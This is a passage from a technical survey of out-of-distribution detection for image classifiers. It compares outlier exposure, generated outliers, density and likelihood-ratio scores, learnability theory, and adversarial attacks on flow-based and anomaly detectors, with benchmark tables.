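The next table shows average FPR@95 on far-OOD images from their experiments, which used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The comparison with CIDER best shows what the outliers add, since CIDER uses the same contrastive loss without them.

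| Method (FPR@95, %) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| VOS | 42.4 | 58.6 | 46.0 |
| NPOS | 14.4 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HamOS | 10.5 | 46.7 | 44.6 |

HamOS improves on CIDER by 5.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.7 on ImageNet-1K. VOS and NPOS don't consistently beat training without outliers, and VOS does no better on CIFAR-10 than the plain energy score, at 41.9%.

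Li and Zhang's main comparison leaves out real outliers. The closest figures come from Wan and colleagues, whose far-OOD tests cover the same kinds of images and whose MSP results are similar. With plain outlier exposure, they got an FPR@95 of 13.1% on CIFAR-10 and 54.8% on CIFAR-100, both worse than HamOS. But Wan and colleagues used a smaller network and no contrastive loss, so training HamOS's network with its contrastive loss and real outliers would be a fairer test. It is at least plausible that generated outliers now match real ones on far-OOD images.

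### Too near or too far

All these methods have to decide how far from the ID data to place the outliers. The ideal classifier derived in the previous section shows what happens if some are too near. Suppose a share $c$ of the generated outliers follows the ID distribution and the rest have density $p_{\text{gen}}$. The weight that the classifier gives to its usual prediction becomes

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda c + \lambda(1 - c)\,p_{\text{gen}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

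With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the weight for an ordinary ID input falls from 1 to 0.91. This lowers confidence on all ID inputs but leaves the ranking by $d$ unchanged, so it would do little harm by itself.

Mistakes at the edge of the data are worse. If the false outliers resemble rare but valid inputs, such as dogs photographed from an odd angle, training lowers the scores of those inputs, which would raise FPR@95. *OVOR* (2024) notes that NPOS can produce outliers that lie within the training data. Tao and colleagues found that adding too much noise hurt detection, which they attribute to overlap with ID data. In the VOS comparison, adding noise to ID features gave a much lower AUROC than training without outliers.

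Outliers that are too far from the ID data cause little damage, but once the classifier gives them uniform probabilities, they contribute almost nothing further to training. The boundary near the ID data can then stay where it was.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared training outliers at different distances. They trained a GAN to produce images that look similar to CIFAR-100 photographs but belong to none of its classes. To measure the second property, they used the disagreement among $T$ classifiers:

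$$I(x) = \mathbb{H}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q^{(t)}(x)\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{H}\big[q^{(t)}(x)\big]$$

Suppose one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is an even split with entropy 0.69, so $I = 0.69$. If both classifiers split evenly between the two labels, $I = 0$. The measure therefore separates unfamiliar images from merely ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues kept only images with a value between 0.4 and 0.8, because lower values indicated overlap with the ID data and higher values indicated images that were too different from it.

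They then applied ordinary outlier exposure to CIFAR-100 classifiers, using one outlier set at a time, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet.

| Training outliers (AUROC) | ResNet-50 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.818 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| Generated near-OOD images | 0.844 | 0.856 |

The nearest outliers gave the best results on both networks. CIFAR-10 photographs came second, although on the WideResNet they were hardly better than house numbers. On the ResNet-50, the generated images also improved detection of SVHN from 0.810 to 0.870, so nearby outliers can help detect distant ones too. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8%.

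Distance may not be the only cause. The generated images imitate the style of CIFAR-100, so the network can't reject them by style alone, though it can easily reject house numbers that way. Mukhoti and colleagues observed that their generated ImageNet images contained patches of real objects in an odd order, so an outlier evidently doesn't have to show a real object to be useful for training.

### Photorealistic outliers from a pretrained model

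*Dream the Impossible* (2023) introduces Dream-OOD, which learns a feature space tied to the names of the ID classes, samples points from its low-density regions, and uses a text-to-image diffusion model to turn them into realistic images. The classifier then trains on these images as outliers. Unlike the outliers in VOS, the images pass through every layer of the classifier, so it can learn new visual features from them.

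The method requires only ID images and class names from the user, but the diffusion model has its own training data. A general text-to-image model learns from a vast number of captioned pictures, which probably include many of the objects that researchers use as unknowns. If a cat-dog classifier trains on generated outliers and then rejects foxes, the generated images may have included foxes. In that case, the method does use outlier data, although the user didn't have to collect it.

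The same concern applies to the main results of NPOS, which rely on CLIP. Some of the benefit may come from CLIP's earlier exposure to the outliers' classes, as with the pretrained models that Li and colleagues tested. It doesn't apply to Lee and colleagues' GAN, which learns from ID data alone, or to VOS and NPOS when the network is trained from scratch. Tao and colleagues report that, with training from scratch, NPOS's FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 is 27.4 percentage points lower than VOS's, although the gap was only 7.1 points in Li and Zhang's reruns with a pretrained ResNet-34.

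Pretrained generators are still just as useful when the outliers are everyday objects. Leakage matters more for the hospital, because a generator that has seen few X-rays may produce unrealistic ones or repeat the normal cases. To measure the effect of leakage, researchers could train one generator on a set of pictures and another on the same set without anything that resembles the test outliers, then compare the resulting detectors.

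## Whether either approach generalises to unseen outliers

A likelihood ratio requires choosing a background model, outlier exposure requires choosing auxiliary outliers, and generating outliers requires choosing where to place them. Each choice is a guess about unseen inputs. Li and colleagues argue that such guesses don't generalise to other outliers, and that a density model, which seems to avoid guessing, estimates the wrong quantity.

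### Density is not the probability of being an outlier

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all inputs are outliers with density $p_{\text{out}}$, and the rest are ID inputs with density $p_{\text{in}}$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular input is an outlier:

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1 - \pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

This probability rises with the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, so the ideal detector ranks inputs by that ratio. A generative model of the ID data estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$, which in general does not determine the ratio.

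Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single numbers. The ID data come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The log of the ratio is then

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = 2x - 2$$

Larger numbers are more likely to be outliers, but the ID density is the same at 3 and −3 because both are three standard deviations from the mean. At 3, the outlier density is $e^4 \approx 55$ times the ID density, while at −3 the ID density is $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ times the outlier density.

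Now suppose the detector uses the density of a model $\mathcal{N}(\mu, 1)$, where we can choose $\mu$. It ranks inputs by their distance from $\mu$, and its AUROC works out as

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad a = \Phi(\sqrt{2}), \quad b = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,(1-\mu)\big)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $t$. The table also shows how far the model is from the true ID distribution, and what happens if the outliers come from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$, a case that Li and colleagues don't consider.

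| Model mean $\mu$ | KL divergence from the ID data | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |
| towards −∞ | towards ∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

For outliers around 2, AUROC keeps rising as $\mu$ decreases, even though the model's density estimate gets worse. Nearly all of the gain in AUROC comes in the first step.

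The last column shows that moving $\mu$ to the left, which produced that gain, ruins the detection of outliers on the left. If outliers are equally likely to come from either side, the density ratio becomes $e^{-2}\cosh(2x)$, which depends only on the distance from zero, and the exact ID density gives the best possible ranking. Density can therefore be an ideal score when we don't know where the outliers lie, even though it is a poor one when we do. It is ideal only if the outliers are spread evenly around the ID data, and Le Lan and Dinh showed that what counts as even depends on the coordinates.

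Li and colleagues give another example, in which a model learns detail irrelevant to the task. Suppose half the ID pictures show dogs, from 1,000 equally common breeds, and half show cats, from ten. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a dog breed a probability of 0.05% and a cat breed 5%, so every dog looks 100 times as unusual as a cat. That difference doesn't help detect aeroplanes. A model that learned only how common dogs and cats are would work better, but someone has to decide which details to ignore.

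The same choice arises with typicality. In the earlier example of a standard normal distribution, a test of length rejects the origin. A test of the average coordinate accepts the origin, because that average is close to zero for a typical sample. The test of the average rejects the point whose coordinates all equal 1, even though that point has the typical length, $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions.

### Do better generative models detect better?

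To see whether the conflict arises on real data, Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet-1K class in the features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then degraded this model in steps by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The likelihood of ID data fell at every step, while the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose.

The degraded model roughly measures plain distance to the nearest class mean. On a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score was already weak on near-OOD ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.554 in OpenOOD, so a cruder distance had a low score to beat. The experiment shows that a better fit can hurt detection, but one network and one outlier set are too few to establish how often this happens.

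They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA faces and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on new faces detected outliers poorly. As the likelihoods improved, AUROC rose at first and then fell. This result is less extreme than the one-dimensional example, since a flow evidently has to fit the faces to some degree before it can detect outliers well.

To test a modern generator, Li and colleagues used the Diffusion Transformer, which was trained on ImageNet-1K and produces 256×256-pixel images. They scored each image by the model's diffusion loss, which approximates the likelihood bound. This worked fairly well on the nature photographs of iNaturalist but failed badly on photographs of textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

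Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence against using the diffusion loss as a score, but weaker evidence against diffusion models, because they didn't test scores that use internal features. Rouzoumka and colleagues' best score was of that kind, and they found that the choice of score affected detection more than the choice of diffusion model.

Likelihood ratios address the Bayes argument more directly because they estimate the quantity it is about, given a chosen background. But the background has to resemble the outliers that actually occur. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, the ratio worked well with clothing as the ID data and digits as the outliers, but failed with digits as the ID data and clothing as the outliers.

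### From training outliers to unfamiliar ones

Outlier exposure also estimates a density ratio, using auxiliary outliers in place of the real ones. In the one-dimensional example, a detector trained on outliers around 2 would learn to reject large numbers. Its AUROC would be 0.921 on similar outliers and 0.079 on outliers around −2. If the auxiliary outliers came from a broad distribution such as $\mathcal{N}(0,25)$, the ideal detector would reject numbers far from zero, with an AUROC of 0.855 on outliers around either 2 or −2. A broad auxiliary set gives up some performance on one kind of outlier to detect others better.

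Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet-597 as the auxiliary outliers, and tested it on six sets of new classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the sets, including textures and house numbers, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They attribute the exception to how little the digits resemble natural photographs.

Outlier exposure had a larger drawback under covariate shift, where it reduced classification accuracy by over 10 points. The test data were noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, along with pictures of the same classes from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Exposure that helps a model detect new classes may therefore make it worse at recognising a familiar object in bad light.

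The ideal exposed classifier wouldn't lose accuracy this way, because mixing in a uniform prediction lowers its confidence but leaves the most likely class unchanged. For example, an ordinary ten-class network might correctly label a blurred image of a cat with a probability of 0.9. If the exposed network gives that prediction a weight of only 0.2 and the uniform prediction a weight of 0.8, "cat" still gets 0.26 and each other class about 0.08. The loss of accuracy must come from how real networks learn, so a different training procedure might avoid it.

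Part of the drop in accuracy could also come from the choice of data. STL-10, CINIC-10 and the auxiliary set all include pictures from ImageNet. If the network learned to treat traces of ImageNet images as a sign of an outlier, its accuracy would fall on STL-10 and CINIC-10. But that can't explain a drop on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Repeating the experiment with auxiliary outliers from another source would show how much this overlap matters.

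Li and colleagues also report a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Wan and colleagues used the same network, auxiliary outliers and benchmark code, but found a drop of only 0.4 percentage points, from 95.1% to 94.6%. Outlier exposure therefore seems to hurt accuracy mainly on shifted inputs.

Someone who wants to keep the original accuracy can use two networks, an ordinary classifier for the labels and one trained with outlier exposure for detection. This doubles the computation, and it doesn't help if the detector rejects the blurred cat before the classifier's label is used. Whether such a rejection is a mistake depends on the purpose. The designers of the self-driving car might want a warning about unfamiliar conditions on its first night drive, but Li and colleagues argue that many users would prefer a correct label.

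An extra class for outliers avoids the uniform predictions, and Li and colleagues call it the most natural way to correct a classifier that has only ID classes. In their test, it worked only for outliers similar to those used in training. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The network classified bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

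Two kinds of outlier make a very narrow training set, though. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved markedly as they increased the number of outlier classes from ten to 30. The keyboard experiment therefore shows that an extra class doesn't automatically generalise to unseen outliers, but it can't show that an extra class trained on a wide variety of outliers would fail.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its object detector has an extra class for outliers and learns to locate and label synthetic ones in the same way as cars or pedestrians. It then also detects real unfamiliar objects. Detectors that only score the boxes an existing network proposes can't detect objects that the network misses.

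### What an algorithm can learn without outliers

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when any algorithm could succeed using ID data alone. They consider a collection of situations, each pairing an ID distribution with an outlier distribution. They call detection learnable for the collection if one algorithm's average error approaches the best achievable error as the ID training set grows, at a rate that holds in every situation.

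If ID data and outliers can overlap, no algorithm can learn the best rule for every set of unseen outliers. In the one-dimensional example, suppose half of all inputs are outliers. If the outliers lie around 2, the best rule rejects everything above 1 and is wrong 15.9% of the time. If they lie around −2, the best rule rejects everything below −1. The ID data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to choose between the rules. The best compromise rejects numbers more than about 1.34 from zero and is wrong 21.7% of the time, however much ID data the algorithm receives.

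In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUROC. They also showed that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR size, so meeting it gives little practical reassurance.

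A more useful condition, called "compatibility", applies when there are only finitely many possible ID distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector is close to the best possible for every outlier distribution that could accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection on images is learnable in the far-OOD case, where the outliers clearly differ from the ID images in both class and style. They don't expect any algorithm to work universally.

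Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the unknown distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between the ID and outlier distributions isn't sufficient for learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It is sufficient if every possible ID distribution, or every possible outlier distribution, has a density that changes smoothly enough.

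Detection is also learnable if there is a fixed gap between outliers and ID inputs, meaning that every outlier is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts an input only if it would not be an outlier in any situation consistent with the training data. Here, that means accepting every input within $\tau$ of a training example and rejecting the rest. The procedure never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the ID region.

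This procedure is a nearest-neighbour detector, so the theorem gives some support to the nearest-neighbour score, provided that the features leave a gap between ID and OOD examples. If the features of dogs overlap with those of cats, there is no gap. The amount of data required is another obstacle. Dividing each axis of the ID region into ten gives ten cells in one dimension but ten billion in ten dimensions, and the training examples may have to fall in nearly every cell.

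These theorems allow for the worst outliers in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are better behaved than this worst case. The theorems also assume that the algorithm sees no outliers in training, so Wang and colleagues present outlier exposure as a way to weaken the conditions.

### The gap between auxiliary and real outliers

When auxiliary outliers are used, Wang and colleagues' error bound includes a penalty proportional to $LW$. Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the auxiliary and real outliers, and $L$ limits how fast the outlier loss can change.

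The penalty can be derived by pairing each auxiliary outlier with a real one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That minimum average is $W$. Moving from the auxiliary outlier to the real one in a pair changes the loss by at most $L$ times the distance between them, so the average loss can rise by at most $LW$.

The guarantee quickly becomes too weak to use. Suppose a ten-class network gives every auxiliary outlier a perfectly uniform prediction, for a loss of 2.30. With $L = 0.5$ and $W = 4$, the bound allows an average loss of 4.30 on real outliers. A network that assigned every real outlier to some class with 92% confidence would have about that loss. Fort's experiments, in which invisible changes to images greatly changed their scores, suggest that $L$ is large for ordinary networks if distance is measured between pixels.

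Exposure can still work when the gap is large, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error. For example, training on photographs helped Hendrycks and colleagues detect emojis, which are far from photographs. Real outliers that are farther from the ID data than the auxiliary ones may even be easier to reject. The theory therefore supports the sceptics' claim that exposure offers no general guarantee, but it doesn't establish how well exposure works on the outliers that systems meet in practice.

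### Results under a shared protocol

According to *RankOOD* (2025), methods that train on outliers are often the strongest but risk overfitting to those outliers. The AUROCs below, from Wan and colleagues' runs on OpenOOD v1.5 with a ResNet-18, are consistent with both claims. T2FNorm rescales features to a fixed length during training and uses no outliers.

| Method (AUROC) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
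|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| T2FNorm | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.798 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.934 |
| Plain outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| Extra class (OCL) | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.889 | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.898 |
| AOE | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.892 |

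In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, plain outlier exposure also beats the nearest-neighbour score, by 0.042 on near-OOD images and 0.030 on far-OOD images. Outlier exposure has its clearest advantage on near-OOD CIFAR images, where one of the two test sets comes from the same source as the auxiliary outliers.

On ImageNet-200, training with auxiliary outliers didn't improve far-OOD detection, which supports the sceptics. All the exposure methods that Wan and colleagues tested, including three not in the table, had a lower AUROC than MSP on the ordinary classifier. The auxiliary outliers were other ImageNet-1K photographs, while the test outliers were textures, plants from iNaturalist, and pictures from OpenImage-O. Adding more of the same outliers may not help either, since in a separate experiment on CIFAR-100 Wan and colleagues found that using more outliers didn't always give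 the best result.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), a study of plant diseases, suggests the opposite. Shah trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from other datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the five classes.

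| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR@95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 100% |
| Energy, no outliers | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 99.6% |
| Separate yes/no outputs | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 74.5% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 84.7% |
| Plain outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 84.7% |
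| Energy margins | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 21.2% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

The extra-class network detected all three sets almost perfectly, although none of them appeared in training. Shah leaves it out of the ranking because it uses labelled outliers, and treats it as an approximate upper bound. But plain exposure and energy margins used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so the comparison seems fair in that respect. Differences in training make it less fair, since the extra-class network started from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier, and plain exposure used a much lower learning rate. An ideal network would rank inputs identically with energy margins and an extra class, so the training procedure may explain much of the difference between those two methods.

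The leaf classifier is also an easier case than Li and colleagues' keyboards and porcupines. Its ID images look alike, so a broad set of other pictures can teach the network that anything without an apple leaf is an outlier. Even the flowers, which Shah counts as near-OOD, are easy to tell from a diseased leaf. An apple disease missing from the training data would be a much harder test, and ImageNet-O probably contains no similar images.

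Some of the improvement doesn't require training on outliers. When Shah replaced the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class, so that the network could reject all five, AUROC on flowers rose from 0.415 to 0.794, close to the 0.826 from plain outlier exposure.

WOODS addresses the gap between auxiliary and real outliers by learning from unlabelled inputs that a deployed system collects. It is trained to reject as many of these inputs as possible while limiting both false alarms on known ID data and classification errors. In principle, the collected outliers come from the distribution the system faces in use. Shah simulated the collection by mixing leaf images with the same ImageNet-O pictures, so WOODS had to learn from the mixture without labels, and its outliers were no better.

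Neither comparison includes a generative detector, and Shah did not test a feature-based distance. Separate experiments on the CIFAR datasets allow a rough comparison. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the diffusion detector DUO reached an AUROC of 0.876 on CIFAR-100 and 0.986 on SVHN in 2026, while plain outlier exposure had reached 0.933 and 0.984 in 2018. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, DUO reached 0.657 and outlier exposure 0.757. Outlier exposure scored higher on the near-OOD pairs, but its auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of both CIFAR datasets.

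### A test that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would hold out whole kinds of outlier. Researchers could divide a large outlier collection into groups such as animals, vehicles, textures, documents and medical scans. They would train a classifier with outlier exposure on all groups but one, test it on the held-out group, and repeat for each group. They would run the same tests on a nearest-neighbour score, a likelihood ratio and a diffusion detector, using the same ID data and no outliers for tuning.

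If Li and colleagues are right, the advantage of outlier exposure over the nearest-neighbour score should disappear on the outlier group left out of training, especially when that group resembles an in-distribution class more than the remaining outliers. If a broad set of outliers is enough, the advantage should persist and grow as researchers add more groups to the training set. Generative detectors would have a clear role if they did better than the classifier trained with outlier exposure on the groups left out, even if they did worse on familiar ones.

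All images would need the same resizing and compression, so that no detector could succeed by recognising their source. The missing group should not appear in any network's pretraining data. The test should also include known classes in new styles, as in the full-spectrum setting that Zhang and colleagues added to OpenOOD. Researchers should report separately how often each detector rejects these images and how often the classifier labels them correctly. Users could then judge the results by whether they want a warning about unfamiliar conditions or a correct label.

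## Attacks on generative detectors

A classifier can ignore any part of an image that doesn't help tell its classes apart, while a generative model has to account for every pixel. One might therefore hope that a tiny manipulation would change a generative model's score even if a classifier's features missed it, and that no tiny change could turn a picture of a house number into a plausible photograph of an animal.

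The goal of detecting attacks on a classifier partly conflicts with the goal of making the detector itself hard to attack. A score that reacts strongly to tiny changes in an image can expose an attack on the classifier, but it also lets an attacker get valid images rejected. It may also help the attacker disguise outliers, since tiny changes can usually push such a score in either direction.

### Why a Gaussian density is fragile

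Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, begin with the simplest flow, a linear one, which gives images a Gaussian density. If $\mu$ is the mean and $K$ the covariance of the pixels, then

$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \mu)^\top K^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Starting from the mean, a step of length $\epsilon$ along a direction with variance $\lambda$ lowers the log-likelihood by $\epsilon^2 / 2\lambda$. The attacker does the most damage along the direction of least variance:

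$$\log p(\mu) - \log p(\mu + \delta) = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2 \lambda_{\min}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.0001$, the loss is 0.01/0.0002 = 50 nats. Here $\epsilon$ is the length of the whole step, not a limit on each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the step spreads evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, each value changes by less than half a brightness level.

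Images have such narrow directions because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose two neighbours each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.99. A step of length 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.04 nats if it brightens both pixels, but by 8 nats if it brightens one and darkens the other.

The average loss is the same for images away from the mean. If the attacker adds the same step to every ID image, the log-likelihood falls by exactly 50 nats on average, though the loss varies between images. By comparison, the log-likelihood of samples from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The loss grows with the square of the step's length. A budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a total length of 1.74, so the loss can reach about 15,000 nats if the narrow direction involves all pixels equally.

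An OOD attack reverses the step by moving an outlier toward the mean. If the outlier lies 0.1 from the mean along the narrow direction, moving it back to the mean along that direction raises its log-likelihood by 50 nats.

The Mahalanobis distance applies the same calculation as a Gaussian density to features instead of pixels, so feature-based scores share this weakness. The only difference is that an attacker has to change the features indirectly, through the network's input.

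Pope and colleagues also analyse retraining the model on attacked images as a defence. For a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, this leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance. If the variance doubles, the attack does half as much damage, but clean images take about 0.14 more bits per dimension to encode. Retraining doesn't help against an attacker who adds the same step to every image, because retraining then shifts the mean without widening the distribution in its narrow direction.

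### Glow and RealNVP under attack

Pope and colleagues then used projected gradient descent to attack the likelihoods of real flows. The table shows Glow's average bits per dimension on ID images, where more bits mean a lower likelihood. The "mixed" models were trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Budget (brightness levels of 255) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, mixed | LSUN bedrooms, ordinary | LSUN bedrooms, mixed |
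|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-10, changing pixel values by two levels was enough to make Glow's likelihoods worse than those of a uniform model, which scores 8 bits per dimension.

The 2.0 million is much worse than the Gaussian calculation would suggest, since doubling the budget can at most quadruple the damage to a Gaussian. One possible reason is that each coupling layer multiplies pixels by $e^{s}$, so changes that raise $s$ in several layers compound. But Glow's losses on bedroom pictures grew only roughly in proportion to the budget, so the much faster growth on CIFAR-10 is not a general property of flows.

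The damage depends more on the direction of the change than on its size. RealNVP needed 2.9 bits for clean CelebA faces, 5.8 after random noise of up to eight levels, and 24.9 after a 50-step attack with the same limit. It needed 17.9 after 20 steps, so an attack longer than 50 steps would probably do more damage.

Pope and colleagues also attacked images of random noise, which Glow's likelihood normally separates perfectly from CIFAR-10 photographs. With a budget of eight levels, the perturbed noise reached likelihoods close to those of real photographs while still looking like noise. An attacker wouldn't need to change SVHN house numbers to make Glow accept them, because their likelihoods are already too high.

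All of these figures are likelihoods, not AUROCs. Once an attacked photograph ranks below every outlier, AUROC is the same whether the photograph needs 14 bits or 2 million. A few extreme images can also dominate an average.

As a defence, mixed training makes the likelihood far more stable, but this does not show that the likelihood would detect outliers under attack. It keeps attacked CIFAR-10 images to 5.9 bits per dimension and raises clean ones by only 0.2, compared with 1.3 when training on attacked images alone. An attack can still move the average image by 2.3 bits per dimension, about twice the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under an ordinary Glow.

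A typicality test wouldn't remove the problem either, because an attacker can aim for the ID average instead of the maximum.

### Claims of robustness

Several generative detectors are reputed to resist attack, but this is hard to judge unless the attack was optimised against the detector's own score. An attack optimised for something else can show that a detector is vulnerable, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness. For instance, *HALO* applied an attack designed for class probabilities to the relative Mahalanobis score. The attack lowered AUROC significantly, which was enough to show that the score is vulnerable, but if it had failed, the score could still have been vulnerable to an attack optimised against it.

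*InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes a flow that detects adversarial attacks. They multiply the shift and scale in every coupling layer by a gate, which is 1 for ID inputs and 0 for outliers. When the gate is 0, the flow leaves the image unchanged and gives it the density of a plain Gaussian, which they argue is lower than the density of ID images. A statistical test sets the gate by comparing 50 test images with 250 ID images.

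InFlow was trained on screenshots from three Atari games and tested on slightly altered screenshots. Across seven perturbation budgets, its AUROC was 0.973–0.998 on Breakout, 0.880–0.981 on Enduro and 0.598–0.654 on RoadRunner. However, the alterations were optimised to make game-playing agents choose bad moves, not to fool InFlow. The results show that InFlow can sometimes detect an attack on another system, as the Mahalanobis score did for Lorenz and colleagues, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets InFlow itself.

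The test also made detection easier by using batches. A batch of 50 altered screenshots is easier to tell from normal ones than a batch with one altered screenshot and 49 normal ones.

A standard gradient attack on InFlow might fail only because the gate jumps between 0 and 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. A convincing test would have to work around this. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the score isn't very stable. With mild Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.229, so the noisy images usually scored as more in-distribution than the clean training images.

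The theoretical case for robustness is stronger for energy-based models. Such a model assigns each image an energy $E(x)$ and a density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. During training, a sampler searches for low-energy images, and the update raises the energy of those that don't resemble the data. An OOD attacker also searches for such images, so this training is a little like adversarial training.

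*Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) cites earlier work for the claim that energy-based models resist adversarial inputs. Its own detection results are for unaltered images, so they don't measure robustness. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers, its model had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.24 for Glow.

The comparison also includes a joint energy-based model, which had an AUROC of 0.67. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced this type of model, which uses a classifier's logits to define a density as well as class probabilities. Its energy might be vulnerable to attack even if its predicted labels are robust, because lowering an outlier's energy is a different goal from changing an image's label.

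### Autoencoders and flows on industrial images

In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked the detectors' own scores on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials in which the anomalies are defects such as scratches. Their attack raises the anomaly scores of normal items and lowers those of defective ones, with a budget of only 2/255.

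| Detector | Method | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | Distances between pretrained features | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| FastFlow | Flow on pretrained features | 0.985 | 0.023 |
| CFlow | Flow on pretrained features | 0.960 | 0.000 |
| APAE | Autoencoder with a defence | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| RAE | Autoencoder for noisy training data | 0.571 | 0.168 |
| PLS | Autoencoder with a defence | 0.464 | 0.160 |
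| AnoDDPM | Diffusion model | 0.832 | 0.353 |
| AdvRAD | Diffusion model | 0.939 | 0.811 |

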